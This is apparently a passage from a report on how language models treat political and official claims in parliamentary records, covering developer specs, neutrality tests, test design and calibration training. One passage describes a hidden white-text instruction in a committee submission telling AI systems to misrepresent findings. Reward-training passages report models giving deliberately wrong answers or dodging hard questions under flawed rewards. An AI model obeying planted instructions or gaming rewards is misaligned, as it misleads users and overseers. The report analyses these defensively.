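A tool would need evidence from outside the debate to catch the falsehood. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested one way to supply it, by giving models a claim together with summaries of fact-checking information retrieved for that claim. The researchers told the models to answer "Not enough information" if none of the information was relevant. According to the paper's full title, models need such curated material even when they can reason at length and search the web.

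A parliamentary tool could do something similar by keeping a second collection of regulators' letters, official statistics and corrections, and searching it whenever the tool quotes a factual claim. Debates contain too many claims for people to check them all, so it would help to pick out the important ones first. Fact-checkers already have software for this. The tool in Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* finds claims worth checking and leaves people to decide whether they are true.

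For Johnson's claim, the second search could return the UK Statistics Authority's letters, and the summary could show the regulator's figure beside his. For most claims, the search would find nothing. The tool should then tell the reader that the quotation is exact but that it found no check of the claim, because readers may assume that a tool that quotes accurately has also checked the facts.

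## What developers ask of their models on official and political claims

A search tool such as Parlex runs on a model that another company trained, so how it treats a minister's figure depends partly on how that company wants its models to handle official claims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have each published a long description of the behaviour they want. Both also test their models for political neutrality, and since 2025 the US government has required neutrality of the models it buys.

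### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its general-access models with a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies.

This is almost the opposite of deference to official status. It doesn't mean Claude should distrust officials, though, because too little confidence is also poor calibration. A statistics office with a good record deserves a lot of trust on how many people have jobs. And when officials disagree with each other, as Boris Johnson and the UK Statistics Authority did in 2022, permission to disagree with them doesn't help Claude work out which of them is right.

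Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be even-handed, like a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, it should give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. But this reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. The constitution also rules out false balance, or presenting two claims as equally well supported when they are not.

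For legislative records, a civil servant is a better comparison than a judge. An English judge is not allowed to rule on a minister's figure. A civil servant who prepares a minister for a debate serves whichever party is in office, but should still point out a wrong number in the draft speech.

The constitution's distinction between clear and ambiguous evidence implies that Claude should state the mass detentions in Xinjiang as fact but present the genocide label as disputed. The employment claim is simpler because 32.5 million is less than 33.0 million, whatever people think of Johnson's economic policy.

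Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement rather than give it strict rules. Askell and colleagues admit that this makes the model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Nobody can work out from the constitution how Claude will handle a particular column of Hansard, so anyone building a parliamentary tool has to test it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also should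 not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

A factual answer can easily look like taking a side. If a user asks whether Johnson was right about employment, "no" is unwelcome to his party, but the answer rests on official estimates and would be the same if the leader of the opposition had made the claim. A model that treated the question as a request for its political opinion might describe two positions without telling the user whether the claim was correct.

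In the version published a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to be objective by describing significant views fairly, explaining how much support each one had, and giving them attention in proportion to that support rather than equal space. Under that rule, a prime minister's claim about employment deserves a mention because he made it, but less weight than the estimates that contradict it.

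Earlier versions of the Spec also ranked the possible outcomes of a question. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI put no numbers on these outcomes, but some invented ones show what the ranking implies. Suppose they are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3 points, and the model thinks that a claim has a probability *p* of being true:

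expected score of a confident answer = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

expected score of a hedged answer = 0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

With these values, the model should state the claim plainly if *p* is above 80 per cent and hedge if it is between 67 and 80 per cent. Below 67 per cent, it should not vouch for the claim, though it can still report who made it. This depends on *p* being calibrated. A model that overestimates how likely ministers' claims are to be true could apply the ranking correctly and still state false ones as facts.

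Users often don't ask whether a claim is true, as when an official only wants a quotation for a minister's speech. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage under which the model should consider how the user might respond to "relevant information" or "overlooked consequences". Askell and colleagues give a similar example from programming, in which Claude fixes the bug the user asked about and points out any others it notices. Likewise, a model asked for a quotation should supply it and mention if the member later withdrew a figure in it.

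Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for legislative records, where the difficult claims tend to be partly right, as Johnson's was.

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. When it tested compliance with an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, so roughly one answer in seven fell short. Those tests covered many areas, from honesty to sensitive situations, so the overall score does not show how often a model mishandles an official claim.

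### A document's authority and its credibility

Both companies limit what a document can make a model do. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI ranked instructions by their source, with its own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Quoted text and search results had "No Authority", so the model was supposed to ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority had told it otherwise. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" in October 2026. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not as commands.

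Authority in this sense is separate from credibility. A Hansard passage has no authority to instruct a model, but it may be excellent evidence of what a minister said. A user can set the model's task and still be wrong about employment. If a developer instructs a model to treat Hansard as authoritative, the model can reasonably do so for the wording of speeches, but the instruction doesn't make the speeches more accurate.

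Suppose a company's submission to a committee contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for AI systems to present the company's claims as the committee's findings. The model should neither follow the instruction nor discard the submission. Askell and colleagues want Claude to take into account that a document contains instructions. Here, the hidden instruction is a strong reason to doubt the company's honesty and a much weaker reason to doubt a court judgment the company attached.

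Askell and colleagues also give examples of how Claude might judge credibility. It might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. A parliament's website is well run and reproduces claims accurately, but the claims themselves vary widely in quality, so it fits neither description. For a time, one such site included false claims about KPMG that Bard had generated, and a model that judged the site as a whole would have trusted them.

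### Tests of political neutrality

Anthropic published its test in November 2025. The researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, covering nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay or analysing an argument. In each pair, they set the same task from opposite political sides, such as making the case for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and making the case for the Republicans'.

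Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each pair of answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether the model engaged with both prompts equally well, rather than writing a full essay for one and a cursory summary for the other. The other two measures are how often the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The scores for opposing views were much lower, at 46 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 28 for Sonnet 4.5.

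Sonnet 4.5 was grading itself and its competitors, so Anthropic repeated the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of individual even-handedness grades, more often than human graders agreed with each other. The gaps of a point or two between the top-scoring models are too small to matter. Anthropic has continued to report results for later models in its system cards, the documents that accompany new releases.

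OpenAI had published a different test the month before. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, it has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is the most objective, on five kinds of bias:

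- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason.

The models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 had about 30 per cent less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The test excluded answers based on web searches, because finding and selecting sources involves separate systems. A tool that answers from retrieved Hansard passages also depends on systems that find and select sources.

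*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that OpenAI never defines "bias" and focuses on the model's behavior, such as whether it voices opinions or repeats a user's charged language. This behavior is worth measuring, because a chatbot that flatters conservatives and lectures liberals, or the reverse, will mislead many people. But neither company's test checks whether the model's factual statements are true.

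Suppose a model states as fact that 420,000 more people were in work in January 2022 than before the pandemic. The table shows how this would probably affect its scores.

| Measure | Probable effect of repeating Johnson's figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: even-handedness | None, if the answer for the other side is equally full |
| Anthropic: opposing views | None, if the answer mentions any objection to the government's record |
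| Anthropic: refusals | None |
| OpenAI: dismissing or amplifying the user's view | None |
| OpenAI: personal opinions | None, because the sentence reads as a statistic |
| OpenAI: one-sided coverage | Worse only if the grader notices the missing objection |
| OpenAI: refusals | None |

A model could repeat every false figure from both main parties and still be perfectly even-handed. Correcting one could even lower its score for even-handedness. If the model wrote one essay for the government and one for the opposition, and only the government's case relied on a false number, the correction would add an extra caveat to that essay. A grader looking for equal treatment might count this as bias, although the difference came from the evidence. A test of whether a model repeats ministers' errors needs to include known errors.

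### The US government's purchasing rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and says developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

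The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and buy, issued detailed guidance on 11 December 2025 that made compliance with the principles a term of new contracts and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the seller's acceptable-use policy, a summary of how it trained and tested the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. A buyer can learn something about the seller's methods from this material but little about whether a given answer is true. A model with excellent results on a neutrality test could still repeat false figures from official reports.

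The truth-seeking principle is still a good standard for contested claims. How it applies depends largely on which information is "reliable". A politician's boast that conflicts with a regulator's published estimates does not make the reliable information contradictory, so the model has no reason to present the question as open.

The order is also an official document that makes contestable claims. Its opening section describes "diversity, equity and inclusion" as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies. A model that follows the neutrality principle should attribute that judgement to the order and not adopt it, even when working for the government that issued the order.

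### When the government is a party to the dispute

Neutrality between political parties is fairly easy to describe, but it is harder to apply to ministers, who speak for both a party and the state. A model that treats ministers' statements as the neutral official position and their opponents' as partisan will favour whoever is in power. When the government changes, the model will favour the other side, even if the facts are the same.

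A better approach is to apply the same standard of evidence to every speaker. The model's confidence in their claims can still differ, since a minister usually has better data than an opposition MP and sometimes more reason to distort them. A developer can test for favouritism by changing the speaker's party, keeping the office, evidence and incentives the same, and checking that the model's confidence doesn't change.

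Purchasing rules create a problem because the customer may be the source of the claim. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the seller may have to pay the cost of removing the model. A developer might then prefer answers that no official could call partisan, and hedge on facts that embarrass the administration. The order doesn't call for such hedging, and its truth-seeking principle weighs against it. But agencies decide whether a seller has complied, and a company with large federal contracts could lose a lot of money.

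The January 6 cases would be a fair test for this pressure. A federal employee who asks whether a court found that Trump engaged in insurrection should get the same answer as a journalist. If the agency's model gave a vaguer answer than the public one, it would no longer be neutral.

Public commitments by developers offer some protection. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI pledges not to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through system messages, the hidden instructions it can add to a conversation. But the pledge does not cover a tool that a government department builds on an OpenAI model with the department's own instructions. If the department published those instructions, outsiders could check whether it had told the model to protect its ministers.

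### Reporting positions or judging them

Some people want models to report each side's position on a political dispute and leave the judgement to the reader. Others want models to say which claims the evidence supports.

Stray (2025), who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, expects AI systems to become the main way people learn about politics. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, he argues that when a model answers a question on a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this "maximum equal approval".

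Suppose 70 per cent of Johnson's supporters and 70 per cent of his opponents approve of an answer that only reports what he and the regulator said, while 50 per cent of his supporters and 90 per cent of his opponents approve of a second answer, which states that employment had fallen. Average approval is the same if the two groups are equal in size, but the first answer does better under Stray's definition. The employment figures affect the choice only through how the two groups react.

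The conflict can be avoided, because Stray's standard requires an answer to include a group's perspective fairly, not to agree with it. Johnson's supporters might well approve of an answer that stated the fall and then explained that payroll employment had risen. Stray also observes that a model can deceive people using only true facts, for example by giving the payroll figure without the total.

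The best argument for reporting positions is that if one widely used model wrongly calls a minister's statement a lie, it may repeat that mistake to millions of people in separate conversations that nobody else sees. Newspapers, by contrast, make different mistakes from one another, and readers can compare them. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that models make little use of a source's reliability. A model that reports positions accurately does less damage when its judgement is bad, and people of all parties are more likely to trust it.

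In a related argument about values, OpenAI says it does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly opposes steering users towards a particular worldview, but adds that ChatGPT shouldn't simply echo or validate what users say. These are good reasons for a model not to rule on how much a government should spend, but much weaker reasons for it not to state how much the government spent.

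The best argument for judging claims is that merely reporting positions rewards false statements. If a minister can turn any fact into a "controversial topic" by denying it, the model will present the denial beside the evidence. The rule gives an honest opponent no such advantage. The user, who asked because they did not know, then has to choose between two claims. Reporting positions also requires judgement, because the model has to decide whose positions to include and in what order.

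The two sides disagree less about principle than about when evidence is clear enough and who should decide. Disagreement among politicians is a bad test, since they can disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A better test is whether an independent source with access to the facts has checked the claim, and whether critics have found a serious fault in the check. Johnson's employment claim easily meets this standard. The claim that Trump grabbed the steering wheel doesn't, so a model should give only a probable answer, and the genocide label for Xinjiang is harder still to judge.

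Readers can also check a judgement more easily when the model states it. If the model writes that employment had fallen by about 600,000 and names the regulator's letter, a reader who suspects bias can read the letter. This partly addresses the worry that one model could mislead millions of people, because an error is easier to find when the model cites its evidence than when the error lies in the choice of which positions to report.

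Some institutions have good reasons not to let a model judge contested claims at all. A parliament's own search tool has to serve members of every party, and if it ruled on one member's honesty, other members could stop trusting it. Askell and colleagues allow businesses that build on Claude to restrict what it does if there is plausibly a legitimate reason, so a parliament could tell it not to rule on members' claims. The tool could still show outside evidence beside a quotation, as long as it told users that it does not assess who is right.

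## Training and testing a model on legislative records

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model is more likely to treat a false claim as true because it appears in Hansard. Such a test would take little work to build, because parliaments publish many of their own errors together with the corrections. Researchers could also use this material to train models to handle official claims better, but they have tried most of the promising training methods only on general knowledge and mathematics.

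### A test that a reader could build

The test needs claims that the tester knows to be true or false, along with some that nobody has settled.

| Type of claim | Example | Where to find more |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected in Hansard | Women make up 51% of the workplace (later changed to 48%). | Parliament's list of corrections |
| Checked by a regulator | More people were in work in January 2022 than before the pandemic. | The UK Statistics Authority's letters |
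| True, from the same speakers | A minister's figure that matches official statistics | The same debates, checked by hand |
| Unsettled | China's abuses in Xinjiang meet the legal definition of genocide. | Debates and rival committee reports |

The true claims should be as specific as the false ones and cover similar subjects, or the model could tell them apart by style. The closest match for an error is its correction, which may differ by a single number. The tester should check every true claim against an independent source, because ministers leave some errors uncorrected and a corrected figure can also be wrong.

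The test presents each claim to the model alone, and then in a short passage labelled as coming from Hansard, a committee report, a newspaper or a blog. Each labelled passage has two versions, one attributing the claim to a Labour minister and the other to a Conservative one. The minister is not named, because a real name would put a politician in the wrong party in one of the versions. That makes nine versions of each claim, or 2,700 prompts for 300 claims.

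For each version, the tester asks the model how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100 per cent. In a separate conversation, the tester asks a question that a user would ask, such as what share of the workforce are women. Both questions are necessary because how a model rates a source doesn't reliably predict whether its answers will follow that source, as Schuster and colleagues found with their two tables. In half of these separate conversations, the model also receives the correction, the regulator's letter or the dissenting report, so that the tester can distinguish a model that ignored a correction from one that never received it.

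### Scoring the answers

The Brier score measures how far stated confidence is from the truth. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts.

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The numbers below are invented.

| Claim | True? | Confidence with no source | Confidence with the Hansard label |
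|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| B | Yes | 60% | 75% |
| C | Yes | 80% | 85% |
| D | No | 40% | 70% |
| E | No | 30% | 55% |
| F | No | 20% | 55% |

With the label, claim D adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 to the total. The average over all six claims is 0.097 without a source and 0.203 with the label, so the label makes this model's confidence much less accurate. The label raises confidence by an average of 10 percentage points for the true claims and 30 for the false ones.

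Real debates probably contain a smaller share of false claims. Suppose nine in ten claims are true and the model treats each kind as it does here. With the label, it scores 0.042 on true claims and 0.365 on false ones, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.042 + 0.1 × 0.365 = 0.074. Without a source it still scores 0.097, so the label now appears to help. A developer who reported only the overall score would miss that the label makes the model do worse on false claims, so the tester should calculate the label's effect separately for true and false claims.

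Some increase in confidence may be justified. The tester can judge whether the increase is too large by converting it to a likelihood ratio. Claim D goes from 40 to 70 per cent, which multiplies its odds by 3.5. That increase is justified only if ministers are 3.5 times as likely to make a claim of this kind when it is true as when it is false. The ratio is 1.7 for claim A and 4.9 for claim F. Unless there is some reason to think ministers are more reliable on F's subject than on A's, the model should not give the same label such different weights.

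Most of the other measures are percentages. If 35 of 50 answers give both the speaker and the date, the model scores 70 per cent for attribution. If the model receives a correction in 20 conversations and mentions it in 12, it scores 60 per cent. The tester should also count answers that invent a correction, because a model could otherwise score well by adding one every time. Unsettled claims have no outcome, so they can't be given a Brier score, but the tester can count how many answers mention the dissent. For the party swap, the score is the difference in average confidence between the Labour and Conservative versions.

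A model could avoid any effect from the label by giving every claim the same low confidence. The table compares the model from the example with three invented models that do not react to the claims.

| Model | Brier score, half the claims true | Brier score, nine in ten true | Effect of the label on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every claim 10% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Gives every claim 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
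| Gives every claim 90% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Example above, with the Hansard label | 0.20 | 0.07 | +30 points |

The model that gives every claim a 10 per cent probability of being true ignores the Hansard label, so it would look flawless if the tester measured only the label's effect. But it loses 0.81 on every true claim, so its score gets worse the more often ministers are right. The model that gives every claim 90 per cent does well in the second column only because its fixed estimate is close to the share of claims that are true. A useful model has to beat all three of these models in both columns, and the label should have little effect on its estimates for false claims.

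### Data from Israel and Canada

The first step in building the test is to find the factual claims in a debate. In a 2025 project described in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, three linguists labelled 4,987 Hebrew sentences from debates and committee meetings of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They marked each claim as worth checking, not worth checking or not a factual proposition. For example, "There are 700,000 pensioners in the State of Israel" is worth checking.

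The linguists also recorded hedges, how certain the speaker sounded, and whether the speaker cited a source. A tester could use these labels to check whether a model's summary makes a cautious claim sound definite.

What is worth checking is partly a matter of opinion. The three linguists gave identical answers for 57 per cent of the 65 sentences they all labelled. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

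The researchers then tried to automate the choice, using 56 sentences with one claim each. GPT-4 labelled 17 correctly from a bare instruction, about as many as random guessing among three labels would get. It labelled 34 correctly when the prompt included definitions and four examples of each label. A much smaller Hebrew model, which the team had trained on the labelled sentences, got 44 right. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the other general model they tried, are now old, and the test was small, so these results are better evidence for the value of labelled examples than for what current models can do. The labels don't show whether a claim is true, so the tester still has to check that.

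In *Automated Fact-Checking of Claims in Argumentative Parliamentary Debates*, Nona Naderi and Graeme Hirst (2018) tried to classify the truth of claims, using questions and answers from Canada's Parliament that the *Toronto Star* had labelled as true, false, stretched or evasive. Their program relied on the wording, with help from a model trained on American fact-checks. It did best at separating evasive answers from others, with an F1 score (which counts both missed cases and false alarms) of up to 83 per cent. That makes sense, because evasion often shows in the wording, unlike a wrong number. The "evasive" label would still be useful in a new test, since a model should not report a minister's refusal to answer as a yes or a no.

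### Where the test could mislead

Fact-checkers look for claims that are important and doubtful, so the share of false claims among those they check is a poor guide to the share in an ordinary debate. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which compares models' verdicts with fact-checkers', takes its claims from web pages marked with ClaimReview, a tag for published fact-checks. A tester who wants to estimate the share of false claims in debates has to check every claim in a random sample from them. If 20 of 200 proved false, the estimate would be 10 per cent, give or take about four points. The tester could then use it to weight the scores for true and false claims.

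Corrected errors are not typical either. The House of Commons Procedure Committee describes the mistakes on the corrections page as non-substantive, such as errors in simple facts and figures, while ministers correct substantive errors through written statements. A test built only from the page would therefore mostly measure how models handle minor errors. The tester should add errors from written statements and regulators' letters, and report those results separately.

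The answers may also be in the model's training data. A test that uses Johnson's employment claim may only measure recall of the controversy. One check is to ask the question first without any passage. If the model gives the right figure, the labelled versions measure whether Hansard can override that answer, which is useful but different from measuring how the model treats an unfamiliar claim.

Using statements that ministers made after the model's training data ends gives better protection. Suvanto and colleagues collected 9,475 British written statements from 2014 to April 2026 to study model-written text, and stored each statement's web address, heading, date, and speaker's title and name. A tester could collect new statements in the same format. The researchers removed column markers and web formatting, which suited their purpose, but a tester needs to keep both because Hansard marks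 corrections with links. Keeping part of the test private also helps, since a published test may end up in the next model's training data.

Software can check whether an answer includes a speaker's name and a date, but a person or another model has to judge whether it endorses the claim. A model that treats Hansard as reliable may mark a repeated error as correct. The tester should give the grader the verified answer, hide the source label where possible, and regrade a sample with the labels swapped to see whether the grades change.

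Using several models as graders, as Anthropic did when it tested political neutrality, only partly solves the problem because the models may make the same mistakes. In one example from *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, fact-checkers had rated a Turkish claim false, but four models rated it true and a fifth gave no verdict. People should therefore grade a sample as well.

### Parliamentary text in training data

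We know that some models were trained on parliamentary debates because their developers published the data. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe a collection of openly licensed text that includes 47,909 documents of UK Hansard. These documents cover Commons debates since 1918, Lords proceedings since 1999, written answers, ministerial statements and the devolved legislatures. When they trained a model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), they repeated the Hansard text six times, so it made up 14.4 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The collection also includes transcripts of US congressional hearings, but they trained the model on only a quarter of the group of government documents that contains them.

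The team chose these weights after training small models on each source and testing them on general knowledge and reasoning. A source that produces good scores on these tests may still contain many false statements by ministers. Hansard supplied almost forty times as many tokens as the collection's news sites, so the model was probably trained on many ministerial claims without the newspaper articles that challenged them. The collection has so little news partly because few newspapers use open licences, and a company that trains on the whole web will have a different balance of sources.

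Other public collections contain legislative records. Reichstag and Bundestag debates and the Bundestag's printed papers make up about 1 per cent of the 154 billion tokens in *The German Commons* (2025). *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) includes speeches from French parliamentary debates. The data for *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) includes Hansard, though books from one large collection make up 97.7 per cent of the text.

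Whether the training text keeps the speaker's name and the date depends on how each team prepared it. Kandpal and colleagues took Hansard from ParlParse, where every speech and speaker has a unique identifier, according to *UK*, the mySociety page where the files are published. They kept each parliamentary session together as one document, but their account doesn't mention names or dates. Even if the text includes both, the documents average about 50,000 tokens, and training software usually splits documents that long, so the date at the top may be in a different piece from the claim. A correction published two weeks later will be in a different document.

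Collections made for research often keep more information about each speech. *hansard speech*, a public dataset of Commons speeches since 1979, has separate fields for the speaker and the date, although the speaker is "Unknown" for some procedural text. *The Bundesrat corpus* (2026) identifies speakers from PDF records of Germany's upper house. The PDFs reprint the speaker's name at the top of a column, so the software has to remove these headers to find where a speech begins. It also leaves other members' interjections out of the speaker's text, which is right for attribution but could separate a false figure from the objection to it.

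Training on debates can also teach a model to sound more certain than the speakers did, because Hansard's reporters cut some of the speakers' hedges. If the aim of training is to imitate members, accuracy may not count at all. *ParliaBench* (2025) trained five models on UK debates, had them write 28,000 speeches, and assessed qualities such as ideological consistency and respect for parliamentary conventions, which a speech can have even if it gets the employment figures wrong.

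### Training on errors and their corrections

One way to use corrections is to train a model on false claims, each marked as false and paired with the right information. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, using 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found false. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions and correct answers, and fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture.

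The models rejected an average of 46 per cent of 200 false claims kept back for testing before this training, and 76 per cent after it. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40 to 52.5 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Only one of the main training results here covers political claims, and the model did worse on them. After training on health claims alone, it rejected 84 per cent of new false claims about health but only 62 per cent of new false claims about politics. Fine-tuning on mistakes about the workforce may likewise do little to prepare a model for a false boast about crime.

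The larger problem is that Raza and colleagues measured rejection only on false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. Their training data could encourage a model to do this, because the claims presented on their own were all false, while the true information came as answers to questions. A model might learn that a political claim presented on its own is usually wrong. The researchers recognise that a model may refuse legitimate requests after this training, but leave the question to future work.

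Pairs of statements from Hansard would make this bias easy to avoid. For every false statement, the training data could include a true one from the same minister in the same format, and the developer could measure how often the model rejects each kind. Including the original passage and its correction in the same prompt would teach the model to use a correction when it finds one, which is more useful than memorising that the right figure is 48 per cent.

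### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Software scores each answer and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess therefore scores no lower than giving no answer, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that a model trained this way is likely to be overconfident.

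The alternative is to have the model state its confidence and to include that in the score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0. A right answer with 90 per cent confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, a wrong one with 90 per cent earns −0.81, and a wrong one with 10 per cent earns −0.01. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states exactly that confidence:

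expected reward = p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions from eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with only one and a third with neither. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The gap was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 per cent. On six other question sets, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward.

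The missing paragraphs in the experiment are like a correction that a search fails to return with the original debate. However, the model could often notice that something was missing, whereas a false statement in Hansard seems to answer the question completely. None of the questions came from political debates, so it is unknown how much the method would help with ministers' claims.

A model's accuracy can depend on the details of the reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Brier penalty alone, without the point for being right. If p is the probability that the model is right, the expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. A model can always make sure it is wrong by giving a wrong answer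 on purpose, and this model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Under some flawed rewards, models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

If a right answer still earns one point but the penalty is doubled, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. This is negative when *p* is below 50 per cent, so the model gains by giving up on hard questions. On one set of questions, this reward cut accuracy from 21 to 10 per cent on the hardest and from 63 to 53 per cent on the easiest. Contested claims are often hard questions, so a developer who punished overconfidence too severely could get a model that avoids them, and might mistake this for caution.

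Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that avoid this incentive but still raise or lower a model's confidence. These rewards mostly shifted confidence as intended, but the most cautious one reduced accuracy on the easier questions in one mathematics set from 53 to 33 per cent.

Other researchers have produced variations on the same idea:

- *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same formula by averaging over users who tolerate different amounts of risk.
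- *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score for the model's confidence in an answer it has already given.
- *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model directly on a version of the Brier score, without reinforcement learning.
- *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while it is reasoning.

Training directly on the scoring rule looks better than reinforcement learning for the claims in the proposed test. Each claim is fixed and the developer knows whether it is true, so the model only has to give a probability and can't answer "Unknown" instead. *Narrow Decision Models* explains that when the right label is known, direct training has the same ideal result as reinforcement learning, without the random variation from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning is still useful for training the model to write full answers with a speaker, a date and any correction.

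Neither approach works for unsettled claims, because nobody can say which answer to reward. Partly correct claims are also difficult. Tan and colleagues assume that every answer is completely right or completely wrong, but Johnson's figure was roughly right for payrolls and wrong for total employment. The developer would have to split such a statement into separate claims before scoring it.

### Answering from sources that conflict

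A calibrated model can still choose badly between two passages if it doesn't know why they disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Arie Cattan, Alon Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements between search results into types, including differences of opinion, outdated information and misinformation. Prompting models to consider the possible conflict improved their answers. This would help a model distinguish an outdated official estimate of British employment from Johnson's claim, which was wrong from the start.

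*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Han Wang, Archiki Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which separate copies of a model each answer from one document. The copies compare their answers over several rounds, and another copy combines the results. On a test that included misinformation, this improved accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points over standard methods. With legislative records, it would be safer to give each copy all the passages from one original source. Otherwise, if a search returned three reprints of the same speech, three copies would defend the same claim.

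Like prompting, training can help. Li, Chu and colleagues found that models became better at telling right assertions from wrong ones after training on varied combinations of sources, and Schuster and colleagues tested a remedy that made a model less sensitive to repetition. But those experiments used common-sense questions, mathematics and fictional facts, and neither of the methods for conflicting search results was designed for parliamentary debates.

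A training set for legislative records could include each question in four versions, with the original statement, the correction, both or neither. The order of the passages should vary, or the model may learn that the last one is always right. Some examples need a false "correction", such as a blog post that disputes a minister's accurate statement, so that the model doesn't learn to believe every objection.

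The final check should use a parliament that the training left out. The Scottish Parliament lists all its corrections on one page, as a witness told the House of Commons Procedure Committee. A developer who trained a model on errors from the Commons could test it on the errors corrected there, with true statements from the same members for comparison.
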